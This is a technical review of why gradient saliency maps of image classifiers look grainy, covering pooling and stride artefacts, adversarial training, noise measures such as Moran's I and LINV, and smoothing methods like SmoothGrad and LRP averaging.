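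The frequencies in their analysis describe how the output varies with the value of a pixel, not with its position in the picture. The result can therefore explain why the derivative at a single pixel fluctuates widely along a short path between images, as Smilkov and colleagues observed. These fluctuations produce visible grain only if the derivatives at neighbouring pixels do not rise and fall together, which the theorem does not cover. The explanation also relies on differentiation amplifying ripples in the output, but a linear model has no ripples and its gradient map can still be white noise.

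Replacing the derivative with a finite difference would show how much of the grain comes from small ripples. The central difference $\big(f(x+h)-f(x-h)\big)/2h$ multiplies the slope of a wave with angular frequency $\omega$ by $\sin(\omega h)/(\omega h)$. In the example above, a step of $h=0.5$ keeps 96% of the slope of the main wave but only about 0.5% of the slope of the ripple. If larger steps remove the grain, amplified ripples probably caused it. Noise from a linear operation would remain, because a linear function has the same slope at every step size. The test takes two forward passes per pixel, so on large images it is practical only for a sample of pixels.

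### Grid patterns from pooling and stride

The operations that image classifiers use to shrink their feature maps leave patterns in the gradient. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window, so in the backward pass the position that held this value receives the whole gradient and the others receive none. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among all positions in the window.

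A strided convolution shrinks the image by moving its filter several pixels at a time, so each pixel meets only some of the filter's weights. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a 2 × 2 filter that moves two pixels at a time over an image of ones. The gradient of the summed output is the filter repeated like a tile:

```
filter        gradient
1  1          1  1  1  1
1 -1          1 -1  1 -1
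              1  1  1  1
              1 -1  1 -1
```

The correlation between adjacent pixels in this pattern is −1/3, which is lower than for white noise. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, all four weights would apply to every pixel away from the border. Each of those pixels would have a gradient of $1+1+1-1=2$, so the map would be uniform there. Shattering does not cause the pattern, because this model is linear and its gradient is the same at every input.

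Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much such operations matter in full-size networks. They plotted the amplitude of the gradient against spatial frequency, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, and fitted a straight line. The flatter the line's downward slope, the more high-frequency content the gradient contains. They then tracked this slope from the output of a ResNet-50 back to its input and found that it jumped where the network shrinks the image and stayed almost constant in between.

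An untrained ResNet-50 had almost the same profile as the trained one, so this part of the noise does not depend on what the network has learned. But random weights can produce noise by themselves, so this comparison alone cannot show that pooling is the cause. A version of the network with average pooling provides stronger evidence, because its gradients had clearly less high-frequency power. The results were similar in VGG-16, where setting the stride of the max-pooling layers to 1 also reduced the noise.

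Muzellec and colleagues found that removing high frequencies helped less in vision transformers, and attributed this to the absence of max-pooling and striding. But a standard vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and applies the same weights to each, which is equivalent to one convolution with a large stride. Its saliency maps could therefore contain a coarser grid.

Patterns from strided convolution are fairly easy to recognise. They repeat every 2 pixels, or every 4, 8 or 16 when several such layers are stacked, so they appear as narrow peaks in the spectrum. They also stay in place when the photograph shifts by one pixel, whereas noise that depends on the image content moves with it. Patterns from max-pooling are harder to identify this way because the position of the largest value depends on the image. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling and retraining the network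 is a better test for them.

### Irrelevant features that pass through the ReLU

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that researchers had built many attribution methods on explanations of the noise that nobody had properly tested. They proposed that the noise occurs because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. A patch of background may hardly affect the decision, but if it makes a unit's input positive, the ReLU passes the signal on, and the gradient at those pixels is usually nonzero.

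To test this, they covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixel values, then trained a network on these images. The patch carried no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient map still had non-zero scores throughout the patch. In the version that compared attribution methods, the patch was identical in every image. Because those pixels never varied during training, nothing directly pushed their gradient to zero. The same filters are also applied to the rest of the image, where they have to respond to real objects.

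In another experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the object in each of 100 correctly classified images and switched off units inside the network in random order, either those on the object or those on the background. Switching off the object units caused a larger drop in the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Yet in the feature maps, the network seemed to retain background and object features about equally often. This last observation is weak evidence because they made it by eye and left the measurement to later work.

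They also followed the gradient back through Inception v4, a later version of the classifier in the junco example. Background regions often had fairly small gradients near the output, but noise built up there as the signal passed back through the layers. To stop this, they introduced Rectified Gradient, which passes the backward signal $R$ through a unit with activation $a$ only if $aR$ exceeds a threshold. This removed nearly all the background noise. Applying a threshold only to the finished gradient map did not have the same effect, which supports the idea that the noise accumulates during the backward pass.

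However, clean maps alone are not strong evidence, because Guided Backpropagation produces clean maps that barely depend on the learned weights. Rectified Gradient with a threshold of zero is equivalent to Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative scores removed.

The irrelevant-feature hypothesis explains why a map has non-zero scores in the background, but not why neighbouring scores disagree, since an irrelevant region could receive a smooth, uniform score. Irrelevant features probably combine with one of the other causes: they produce the background scores, and pooling, stride or sharp changes make those scores grainy. If irrelevant features are the dominant cause, the noise should be concentrated where switching off units makes little difference to the output, whereas a stride pattern should cover the whole image.

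### Training against adversarial noise

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist adversarial noise, small changes to an image that are meant to fool it. It leaves the architecture unchanged, so it helps separate the effects of training from those of pooling and stride.

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 1,735 ImageNet images that all four networks classified correctly. The ordinary networks produced noisy gradient maps, while the adversarially trained networks produced maps with recognisable structure, such as the outline of a goblet. Both versions of each network had the same pooling and stride, so these cannot fully determine how grainy a map looks.

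They also added random noise to each image and compared the gradient maps from before and after. The average Spearman correlation between the maps was about 36 times as high for the adversarially trained networks as for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the average for the ordinary networks must have been below 0.03. This supports part of the shattering explanation, because it shows that a moderate change in the input can make a trained network's gradient almost unrelated to what it was before. It does not show that depth is responsible, and the large difference between networks with the same number of layers suggests that training matters at least as much.

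Recent theory offers a reason why adversarial training changes the gradient. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the most that a linear score $w\cdot x$ can move is

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| .$$

Resisting the attacker therefore means keeping the sum of the absolute gradients small, and penalizing this sum tends to set many of the gradients to exactly zero. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in one feature and by ½ in another, and the score has to differ by 1 between them. The weights $(0.8, 0.4)$ achieve this with the smallest sum of squares, but their absolute values add up to 1.2. The weights $(1, 0)$ also achieve it, and their absolute values add up to only 1, so the penalty is smaller when the network uses one feature and ignores the other.

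*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The proof uses a training objective that closely resembles adversarial training and coincides with it for certain loss functions. As the amount of data and the number of units grow, and the attack budget and weight penalty shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable risk. If several classifiers share that risk, the objective selects one with a small average sum of absolute gradients, balanced against a measure of complexity. Equally good classifiers can therefore have very different gradient maps. In a toy example with a region where either class is an equally good answer, ordinary training produced a rapidly oscillating boundary through the region, while adversarial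 training produced one with long straight sections.

A sparse saliency map can still look grainy if it consists of a few isolated bright pixels on a black background. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measures sparsity with the Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the score. Adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on Imagenette, where the attack budget was much smaller. On all three of the paper's datasets, adversarial training also made the maps change more relative to changes in the network's output. Adding a layer that blurs the feature maps inside the network reversed some of this added sensitivity and kept nearly all of the sparsity.

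The same paper links unstable maps to the curvature of the learned function, using a single-layer model, $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$. Its gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, so the map is always a multiple of the same weights $w$. Curvature in $H$ can strengthen or weaken the map or flip its sign, but cannot make it more or less grainy. The analysis therefore covers how a map changes between inputs, but explaining the grain within a map would require a model with more layers.

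### Artefact or accurate picture of the model

The unmodified gradient is the exact derivative of the class score wherever that derivative exists, so the grain cannot be a calculation error. Researchers disagree about whether the grain contains useful information about how the model reached its decision.

Muzellec and colleagues consider the graininess an artefact. Their main evidence is a test of how well the gradient predicts the change in output for a small step $\delta$, using the estimate $\delta\cdot\nabla f(x)$. After they removed the gradient's high spatial frequencies, the prediction error stayed close to that of the full gradient, even when only the very lowest frequencies remained. Replacing the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled copy of itself gave much larger errors. They concluded that the high frequencies carry little information about the model.

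The scope of this conclusion depends on how each step changes the pixels. If a step changes neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, the rapid ups and downs of the gradient's high-frequency part cancel out, whatever the model does. If a step changes each pixel independently, they do not cancel, and removing high frequencies that hold much of the gradient's power should make the prediction clearly worse. The test shows that the grain is irrelevant to the kind of change it used, but the grain can matter a great deal for adversarial noise.

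Kim and colleagues' random patch is stronger evidence that high scores can be misleading, because the patch's true relevance is known to be zero. They also removed the pixels that each method scored highest from all the images, trained new networks and measured the accuracy. A good method should lower the accuracy more than random removal does. On a summary score where lower is better, the gradient got 0.5568 and random removal 0.5562, so the gradient was no better than chance at finding important pixels. Gradient × Input did somewhat better, at 0.5408. All the differences were small, and each value rests on only three networks per removal level.

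Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the grain reflects a real reliance on fine detail. Their smoother networks had less grainy maps, but also lower accuracy when trained without an accuracy limit. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 56%, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. Both results would be expected if ordinary networks gain accuracy from fine patterns that the smoother ones cannot use. But smoother activation functions and adversarial training can also lower accuracy by making training harder, so the results don't prove this explanation.

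Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, found that reliance on fine detail differs between architectures. Their attribution method disturbs the low and high frequencies of the input image separately, with an adjustable balance between them. They evaluated the maps with the insertion test, which measures how quickly the model recovers its prediction as the highest-scoring pixels are restored. Two of the five architectures did best with a balance that favoured high frequencies. This counts against treating all fine detail as noise. But these are frequencies in the input image, and a model can rely on sharp edges in a photograph without having a grainy gradient map.

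Herdt and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing the grid pattern itself. They computed maps at the hidden layers of ImageNet classifiers, leaving the forward pass unchanged but altering the backward pass so that each position received a signal from every filter weight. They scored the maps with insertion and with deletion, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how quickly the prediction falls. Insertion improved by 0.8%, but deletion became 16% worse. Replacing the strided convolutions with smoother layers trained to imitate them gave a similar result. The researchers suggest that the stride may actually make the original models depend more on some pixels than on others, in which case the grid is an accurate part of the map.

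Another possible explanation comes from a control experiment by Muzellec and colleagues. They scored random maps unrelated to the model: smooth blobs in random places, and the same blobs with their pixels scattered over the image.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 |
| Random scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 |

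Scattered random pixels scored almost as well as the gradient on deletion, and much better than the blobs. Deleting isolated pixels across an image seems to disrupt a classifier regardless of which pixels they are. Deletion therefore gives maps better scores simply for being grainy, and this bias may explain the worse scores that Herdt and colleagues reported. Insertion has less of this bias, and the smoother maps scored slightly better on it.

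On balance, the evidence suggests that much of the grain accurately describes how a model responds to tiny, independent changes in the input pixels, but is a poor guide to which parts of the image determined the prediction. Someone studying adversarial noise has reason to keep it, while someone who wants to know whether a classifier relied on the bird or the branch can treat most of it as noise.

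Removing the noise can make different models look more alike. Bansal and colleagues found an average SSIM of 0.239 between the gradient maps of the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-50. When they used Guided Backpropagation for the ordinary network, the average rose to 0.377, although neither network had changed.

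## Measuring the noise in a map and smoothing it out

Noise alone can lower the similarity score between two saliency maps, so it helps to measure how grainy each map is before comparing them. Some measures compare neighbouring pixels within one map. Others recompute the map for a slightly changed input and check how much of it stays the same.

### Differences between neighbouring pixels

Moran's $I$, a statistic common in geography, measures spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby values to resemble each other. For $N$ pixels with scores $a_i$, let $z_i$ be the score of pixel $i$ minus the mean score. Then

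$$I=\frac{\tfrac1K\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,z_i z_j}{\tfrac1N\sum_i z_i^2},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixels $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $K$ is the sum of all the $w_{ij}$. The numerator is the average product over pairs of neighbours, and the denominator is the variance of the map. The neighbour correlations of 0.67 and 0 for the four small maps A to D were values of Moran's $I$. A positive value means that similar scores form patches, a value near 0 means that neighbouring scores are unrelated, and a negative value means that high and low scores alternate.

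Shuffling the scores shows what values of $I$ to expect by chance. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) shuffles the attribution scores among fixed positions many times and recomputes $I$ each time. For an image of 50,000 pixels, the resulting values of $I$ have a standard deviation of about 0.003. A map with $I=0.02$ would easily pass the significance test but still look like static, so the size of $I$ matters more than its significance.

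Moran's $I$ also depends on how the map was prepared. *TopoLM* (2024), which measures clustering in a language model and in brain scans, warns against setting low values to zero first, because the resulting patches of zeros inflate $I$. Taking absolute values can inflate it too. If the signs of the gradient are random but its size varies smoothly across the image, $I$ is about 0 for the signed map and positive for the absolute one. Extreme pixels pull $I$ towards 0 because they add far more to the denominator than to the numerator. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, and they capped the scores at the 99th percentile for display, which is also useful before computing $I$.

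*Better than Average* (2026) replaces negative values of $I$ with 0 because checkerboard patterns are not expected in its maps of segmentation uncertainty. Strided convolutions do produce such patterns in saliency maps, so negative values are informative there.

Total variation adds up the differences between adjacent pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{adjacent}}|a_i-a_j| .$$

Doubling every score doubles the total variation, so maps must be on a common scale before their total variation can be compared. Herdt and colleagues subtract the mean from each channel and divide by the mean absolute score.

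Low total variation does not make a map better. In one experiment, Herdt and colleagues averaged each strided convolution over four shifted copies of its input, in both the forward and backward passes. They computed maps with DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation with its value for a baseline image. Total variation fell by 17%, more than with either of their other two methods. But ResNet-34's accuracy dropped from 73% to 53%, and insertion scores across the ImageNet models were 7% lower.

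### Two estimates of noise variance

Myana and colleagues adapted two noise estimators from image processing and proposed them alongside their attribution method, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG). The first, LINV-C, slides this filter over the map:

```
 1  -2   1
-2   4  -2
 1  -2   1
```

The filter cancels anything that changes at a constant rate along the rows or along the columns, and leaves irregular variation. For white noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the squared response averages $36\sigma^2$, since 36 is the sum of the squared filter weights. For a map $A$ of height $H$ and width $W$, the estimate is therefore

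$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{36(H-2)(W-2)}\sum (A*S)^2,\qquad \text{LINV-C}=-\log_{10}\sigma^2,$$

where $A*S$ is the filtered map. Higher values of LINV-C mean less noise.

LINV-P cuts the map into small patches and finds the main patterns of variation among them. Real structure should produce a few patterns with large variances, while noise should spread its variance evenly over all the patterns. LINV-P removes the largest variances until the mean of those left equals their median. With variances of 9, 4, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, it removes the 9 and the 4 and estimates the noise variance as 1.0. LINV-P can count a grid pattern that repeats in every patch as structure, although LINV-C treats much of it as noise. Both methods can count irregular fine texture as noise.

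The table below shows three of the measures for four maps of 4 × 4 pixels with scores of +1 and −1. Each map has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Map | Moran's $I$ | Total variation | Noise variance by LINV-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half positive, right half negative (map A) | 0.67 | 8 | 0 |
| Irregular grain (map C) | 0 | 24 | 0.44 |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Checkerboard | −1 | 48 | 7.1 |

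The striped map could accurately show that a model relies on the bars of a cage, yet it has the same Moran's $I$ and total variation as the irregular grain. LINV-C separates the two only because the stripes are vertical. It responds to fine diagonal edges, and its estimate for the checkerboard is seven times the map's variance.

LINV also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 10 divides $\sigma^2$ by 100 and raises LINV by 2, although the picture is the same. Dividing the map by its standard deviation before computing LINV removes this dependence, and $\sigma^2$ then estimates the noise as a fraction of the map's variance.

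Sparsity measures are a poor substitute for any of these. Myana and colleagues found that IDGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients that weights pixels by their squared gradients, had the highest Gini index on five of six classifiers but the worst overlap with the actual objects on all six, because a few isolated spikes held most of the score. The Gini index does not depend on where the pixels are, so a compact object gets the same value as the same pixels scattered across the map.

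### Agreement between maps of nearly identical inputs

Measuring a single map cannot establish whether its fine detail is noise. Recomputing the map on a slightly different input provides better evidence, because shattering noise should change while an edge that the model consistently uses should stay in place.

The simplest version adds two independent samples of faint noise, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, to the image and correlates the resulting maps $M$. Suppose that each map is the sum of a signal that both share, with variance $V_s$, and noise with variance $V_e$ that is independent between the two. The covariance of the maps is then $V_s$, and the correlation is

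$$r=\mathrm{corr}\big(M(x+\varepsilon_1),\,M(x+\varepsilon_2)\big)=\frac{V_s}{V_s+V_e}.$$

This correlation is the signal share, the fraction of a map's variance that is not noise. A correlation of 0.25 means that about a quarter of the variance is repeatable.

This calculation counts repeatable grain as signal. The grid pattern from a strided convolution, for example, stays the same when the pixel values change slightly, and an edge detector that ignores the model would have a correlation near 1. The correlation also depends on the size of the change. In a ReLU network, a change too small to switch any unit leaves the gradient the same, so the correlation is 1 however grainy the map looks. If the change alters the prediction, the two maps explain different outputs. It is therefore best to report the correlation at several noise levels, together with the change in the class score.

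Published stability measures usually record the worst case within a small range of inputs. If $e_x$ is the map for input $x$, maximum sensitivity is the largest distance between maps,

$$\mathrm{MS}=\max_{x'}\lVert e_x-e_{x'}\rVert_2 ,$$

where no pixel of $x'$ differs from $x$ by more than a chosen amount. The local Lipschitz constant divides this distance by the distance between the inputs. Both measures shrink when a method produces smaller scores. Relative input stability avoids this by dividing the change in the map by the size of the map, and the change in the input by the size of the input:

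$$\mathrm{RIS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\lVert e_x-e_{x'}\rVert_2/\lVert e_x\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2/\lVert x\rVert_2}.$$

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Myana and colleagues estimated these measures from 50 random changes to each of 100 ImageNet images. For ResNet-101, maximum sensitivity was 0.14 for SmoothGrad and 0.69 for Integrated Gradients, so SmoothGrad seemed about five times as stable. But relative input stability was 102 for SmoothGrad and 30 for Integrated Gradients, which makes Integrated Gradients more than three times as stable.

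### Why averaging over noisy copies works

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at $n$ noisy copies of the image. If the noise in these gradients is independent from copy to copy, the variance of its average is

$$\mathrm{var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n e_k\Big)=\frac{1}{n^2}\cdot nV_e=\frac{V_e}{n},$$

where $e_k$ is now the noise at one pixel in copy $k$. The signal is the same in every copy, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and the signal share rises from $r$ to

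$$\frac{V_s}{V_s+V_e/n}=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

A signal share of 0.25 rises to 0.77 with 10 copies, 0.94 with 50 and 0.97 with 100. Smilkov and colleagues likewise saw little visible improvement beyond 50 copies.

The calculation depends on low correlation between the noise at nearby inputs, which shattering produces. If the noise in any two copies has correlation $c$, the average noise over $n$ copies has variance $V_e\big(c+(1-c)/n\big)$, which never falls below $cV_e$. With $c=0.2$ and an initial signal share of 0.25, averaging 50 copies raises the share only to 0.61, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 0.63. Grid patterns are an extreme case because they hardly differ between copies, so averaging barely reduces them.

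A very low initial signal share also limits how much smoothing helps. Bansal and colleagues measured a correlation below 0.03 for ordinary classifiers. If the signal share were 0.03, averaging 50 copies would raise it to about 0.61, and reaching 0.94 would take more than 500.

The other setting is the noise level, for which Smilkov and colleagues preferred a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values. They chose this by looking at the maps and noted that the best level depends on the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses 5–20% with about 50 copies. Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best.

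### The average is the gradient of a blurred model

The expected SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of another model, whose output at $x$ is the average output of the original over noisy copies of $x$:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \nabla f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient can move inside the average because a ReLU network is continuous and its slopes are bounded. This holds only for averages of signed gradients, not for averages of absolute or squared ones.

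For a single ReLU, the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=0$. In the blurred model, the slope rises gradually and equals the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ is positive. At $x=-\sigma$ the slope is 0.16, so the feature gets a positive score even though the unit is off and a tiny change in the input would not affect its output.

Blurring with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies a wave $\sin(\omega x)$ by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$. For the earlier example, $f(x)=\sin x+0.01\sin(100x)$, blurring with $\sigma=0.05$ keeps 99.9% of the main wave and less than 0.001% of the ripple. The output changes by about 0.01 at most, but the gradient loses half its average squared size because the ripple and the main wave contributed equally to it.

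Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the procedure in terms of frequencies. Differentiation strengthens high frequencies and noise suppresses them, so together they select a band in between. For averages of squared gradients, the factor applied to the power at frequency $\omega$ is $\omega^2e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ halves the frequency at which this factor peaks. Two noise levels can therefore produce contradictory maps of the same model, and they proved that even a single pixel's scores at different noise levels can contradict each other. They suggest choosing $\sigma$ to match the model's own frequencies, or combining maps from several noise levels. Anyone comparing methods needs at least to fix $\sigma$ in advance and report it.

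Using more copies brings the average map closer to its expected value, but does not remove grain from the expected map itself. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) explicitly distinguishes the average from its expected value. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some noise remains even in the expected map, and proposes an adaptive way of sampling the copies to reduce it. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as unclear whether the average converges at all, and whether it represents the original gradient faithfully. The doubt about faithfulness is more serious, because for a ReLU network and a fixed noise level the gradient is bounded, so the law of large numbers guarantees convergence.

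### The explanation gap

A smoothed map describes a smoothed model, and the smoothed model may behave differently from the one in use. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap between a model $f$ and the model $\tilde f$ that a method implicitly explains as

$$\mathcal G(f,\tilde f)=\int\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\rVert_2^2\,dx ,$$

taken over the data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero because it explains $f$ itself. For most other methods nobody has access to $\tilde f$, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy: the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the method's maps and that of the plain gradient maps.

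The table gives their averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. Each cell shows the expected frequency, with the proxy for the gap in parentheses.

| Method | Small ReLU network | Same network with softplus | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
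| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |
| LRP | 0.394 (0.005) | – | 0.282 (0.019) | – |

(The paper prints 1.133 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but only 0.133 fits the difference of 0.130.)

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27% in the small ReLU network, but by only about 6% in ResNet-50 and hardly at all in the transformer. Its gap was larger where it lowered the frequency more, so smoothing has a greater drawback in those networks, at least by this measure.

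A large difference in frequency shows that a method's maps differ from the gradient, but maps with similar frequencies can still disagree. The map for a different class, or the same map shifted sideways, could have exactly the same expected frequency. Guided Backpropagation's frequency gap of 0 on the transformer therefore does not by itself establish that its maps are faithful.

Faithfulness tests also suggest that smoothing can make a map less faithful to the model. Myana and colleagues found that SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score of six methods on all six ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-101 it scored 0.18, compared with 0.40 for Integrated Gradients. Yet on every classifier, its maps overlapped better with the actual objects than Integrated Gradients maps did. Smoothing may help a map cover the object but make it worse at ranking individual pixels. However, smoothing is not the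 only difference between the two methods, because Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the distance from the baseline.

Checking whether the blurred model still detects the object takes almost no extra computation, because SmoothGrad's forward passes already produce the class score for each noisy copy. The average of these scores is the blurred model's output. If the original model gives an image a high score for "junco" and the average score is far lower, the smoothed map explains a model that barely detects the bird.

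### Averaging along a path

Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but along a line from the baseline to the image. Neighbouring points on the line can have similar gradients, so 200 steps may provide far fewer independent samples. Multiplying by the difference between image and baseline then adds the image's edges to the map. In the table above, the method left the grain almost unchanged in all four networks.

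ERIG keeps the path but changes how each step divides the change in output among the pixels. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$, the pixel's share is

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the shares are spread. A small $\tau$ gives nearly everything to the pixels with the largest gradients, while a large one treats all pixels almost equally. Myana and colleagues proved that the part of a map's instability that comes from changes in these shares has an upper bound proportional to $1/\tau$. They settled on $\tau=3$ by experiment.

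Across six ImageNet classifiers, ERIG had LINV-C values of 16.8 to 20.7, while the best competing method on each had 10.1 to 10.8. Much of this difference is probably due to scale. When the squared gradients are small compared with $\tau$, the shares are approximately

$$w_i\approx\frac1N\Big(1+\frac{g_i^2-\overline{g^2}}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $\overline{g^2}$ is the mean squared gradient over the $N$ features. Multiplying $\tau$ by 10 then makes the differences between pixels 10 times smaller and raises LINV by 2, without changing the pattern. A LINV of 20 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-10}$, which suggests that the maps were not on a common scale.

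ERIG's maps for ResNet-101 compressed to 27% of their original size as JPEG images and IDGI's to 28%, although their LINV-C values were 16.8 and 9.4 respectively. Myana and colleagues take this to mean that compression misses noise that LINV detects, but a difference in scale would produce the same result. ERIG does have an advantage that scale cannot explain. When Myana and colleagues rescaled all the maps to the same range, ERIG's overlapped best with the objects on all six classifiers.

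### Filtering the map or changing the network

Blurring a finished map takes less computation than SmoothGrad because it needs only one map. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested blurring on grids of images and measured the share of attribution that fell in the correct cell. Blurring maps from Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input usually increased this share more than SmoothGrad did, except for Gradient × Input on a ResNet-18, where blurring did not help. Blurring also moved some attribution into neighbouring cells, which lowered scores on a second test.

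A spatial blur makes any map smoother, even one that contains no information. Replacing each pixel of a white-noise map with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it makes adjacent pixels share 6 of their 9 values. This raises their correlation from 0 to 6/9, or 0.67, which is the Moran's $I$ of the smooth map A. After a spatial blur, Moran's $I$ and total variation mostly measure the blur. Low-pass filtering of the gradient, the remedy Muzellec and colleagues studied, has the same limitation.

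Training with a smooth activation function reduces the noise. In the table above, switching to softplus lowered the expected frequency of the plain gradient by more than any attribution method did on the ReLU network. The gap is zero because the map describes the model that was trained. But this method requires training a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) leaves the trained model unchanged and uses a formula to soften the on-off switching of its units when computing the explanation. This avoids repeated sampling, but the result is no longer the model's own gradient.

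LRP-type rules also change only the backward pass, and they do not guarantee a smooth map. In the table, LRP left the expected frequency almost unchanged in the small network and raised it in ResNet-50. Rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately can behave quite differently, including when a user averages their maps.

### How fast averaged maps settle

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied how many maps such an average needs. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $m$ independent values is likely to stray from its expected value. If each value lies in a range of width $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most

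$$R\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac2\delta}\;\frac1{\sqrt m}.$$

The error falls as $1/\sqrt m$ for both gradients and LRP, so halving it takes four times as many maps. This is the same rate as in the SmoothGrad calculation, where the noise variance fell as $1/n$ and its standard deviation therefore fell as $1/\sqrt n$.

The methods differ in $R$. For the gradient, the bound on $R$ contains the product of the weight norms of all the layers, so large weights can make it very large. LRP-β divides a unit's relevance separately among its positive and negative inputs, in proportion to their contributions. Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles every contribution and leaves the proportions unchanged, which is why the weight norms drop out. For a network with $n$ layers,

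$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \beta=0,\\ 2^{\,n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} & \beta>0.\end{cases}$$

These bounds are too loose for choosing a sample size. With $\beta=1$ and 50 layers, $R$ is about $10^{30}$. Even with $\beta=0$, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% probability takes 185 maps, and an error of 0.1 is very large when a total relevance of at most 1 is spread over 50,000 pixels.

Binder and colleagues averaged two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 maps for each of 1,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two averages. On ResNet-50, with 25 maps per set computed on noisy copies of each image, the median distance for squared gradients was 447 times that for LRP with $\beta=0$ and 69 times that for $\beta=1$. After they scaled each average to the same length, the ratios fell to 2.2 and 1.0, so nearly all of the difference had come from the size of the scores.

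With 100 maps, the scaled ratios rose to 3.1 and 1.3. LRP averages therefore settle faster in most of these comparisons, but by a factor of a few, not hundreds. Binder and colleagues also suggest that the independence from weight norms explains why LRP maps change little when researchers randomise a network's weights. A bound on the range of the scores limits how much a map can change but does not predict how much it will change within that range.

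### When the map moves

The argument for averaging holds only if noise raises and lowers the score at each pixel while the signal stays in place. If the signal moves between noisy copies, averaging smears it out. For example, if the map from one copy has a single peak at pixel 3 and the map from another has the same peak at pixel 5, their average has a peak at each pixel, half as high, and matches neither map.

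Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, argue that this happens in weather forecasting. To explain a neural network's forecast of rain around Paris, they took its gradient with respect to the west-east wind high in the atmosphere, on a grid with points about 2.5 km apart. For noise levels below 0.4, the forecast error grew by less than 1%, but the centre of mass of the gradient map moved by 10–15 km on average, or four to six grid points. When the network fed its own forecasts back in to predict five hours ahead, the shift reached about 115 km.

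They give two reasons to expect such shifts. In a max-pooling layer, noise can change which position holds the largest value, and the whole gradient then goes to the new position. In a transformer, noise can change which parts of the input attend to one another, and the gradient then flows through the new connections.

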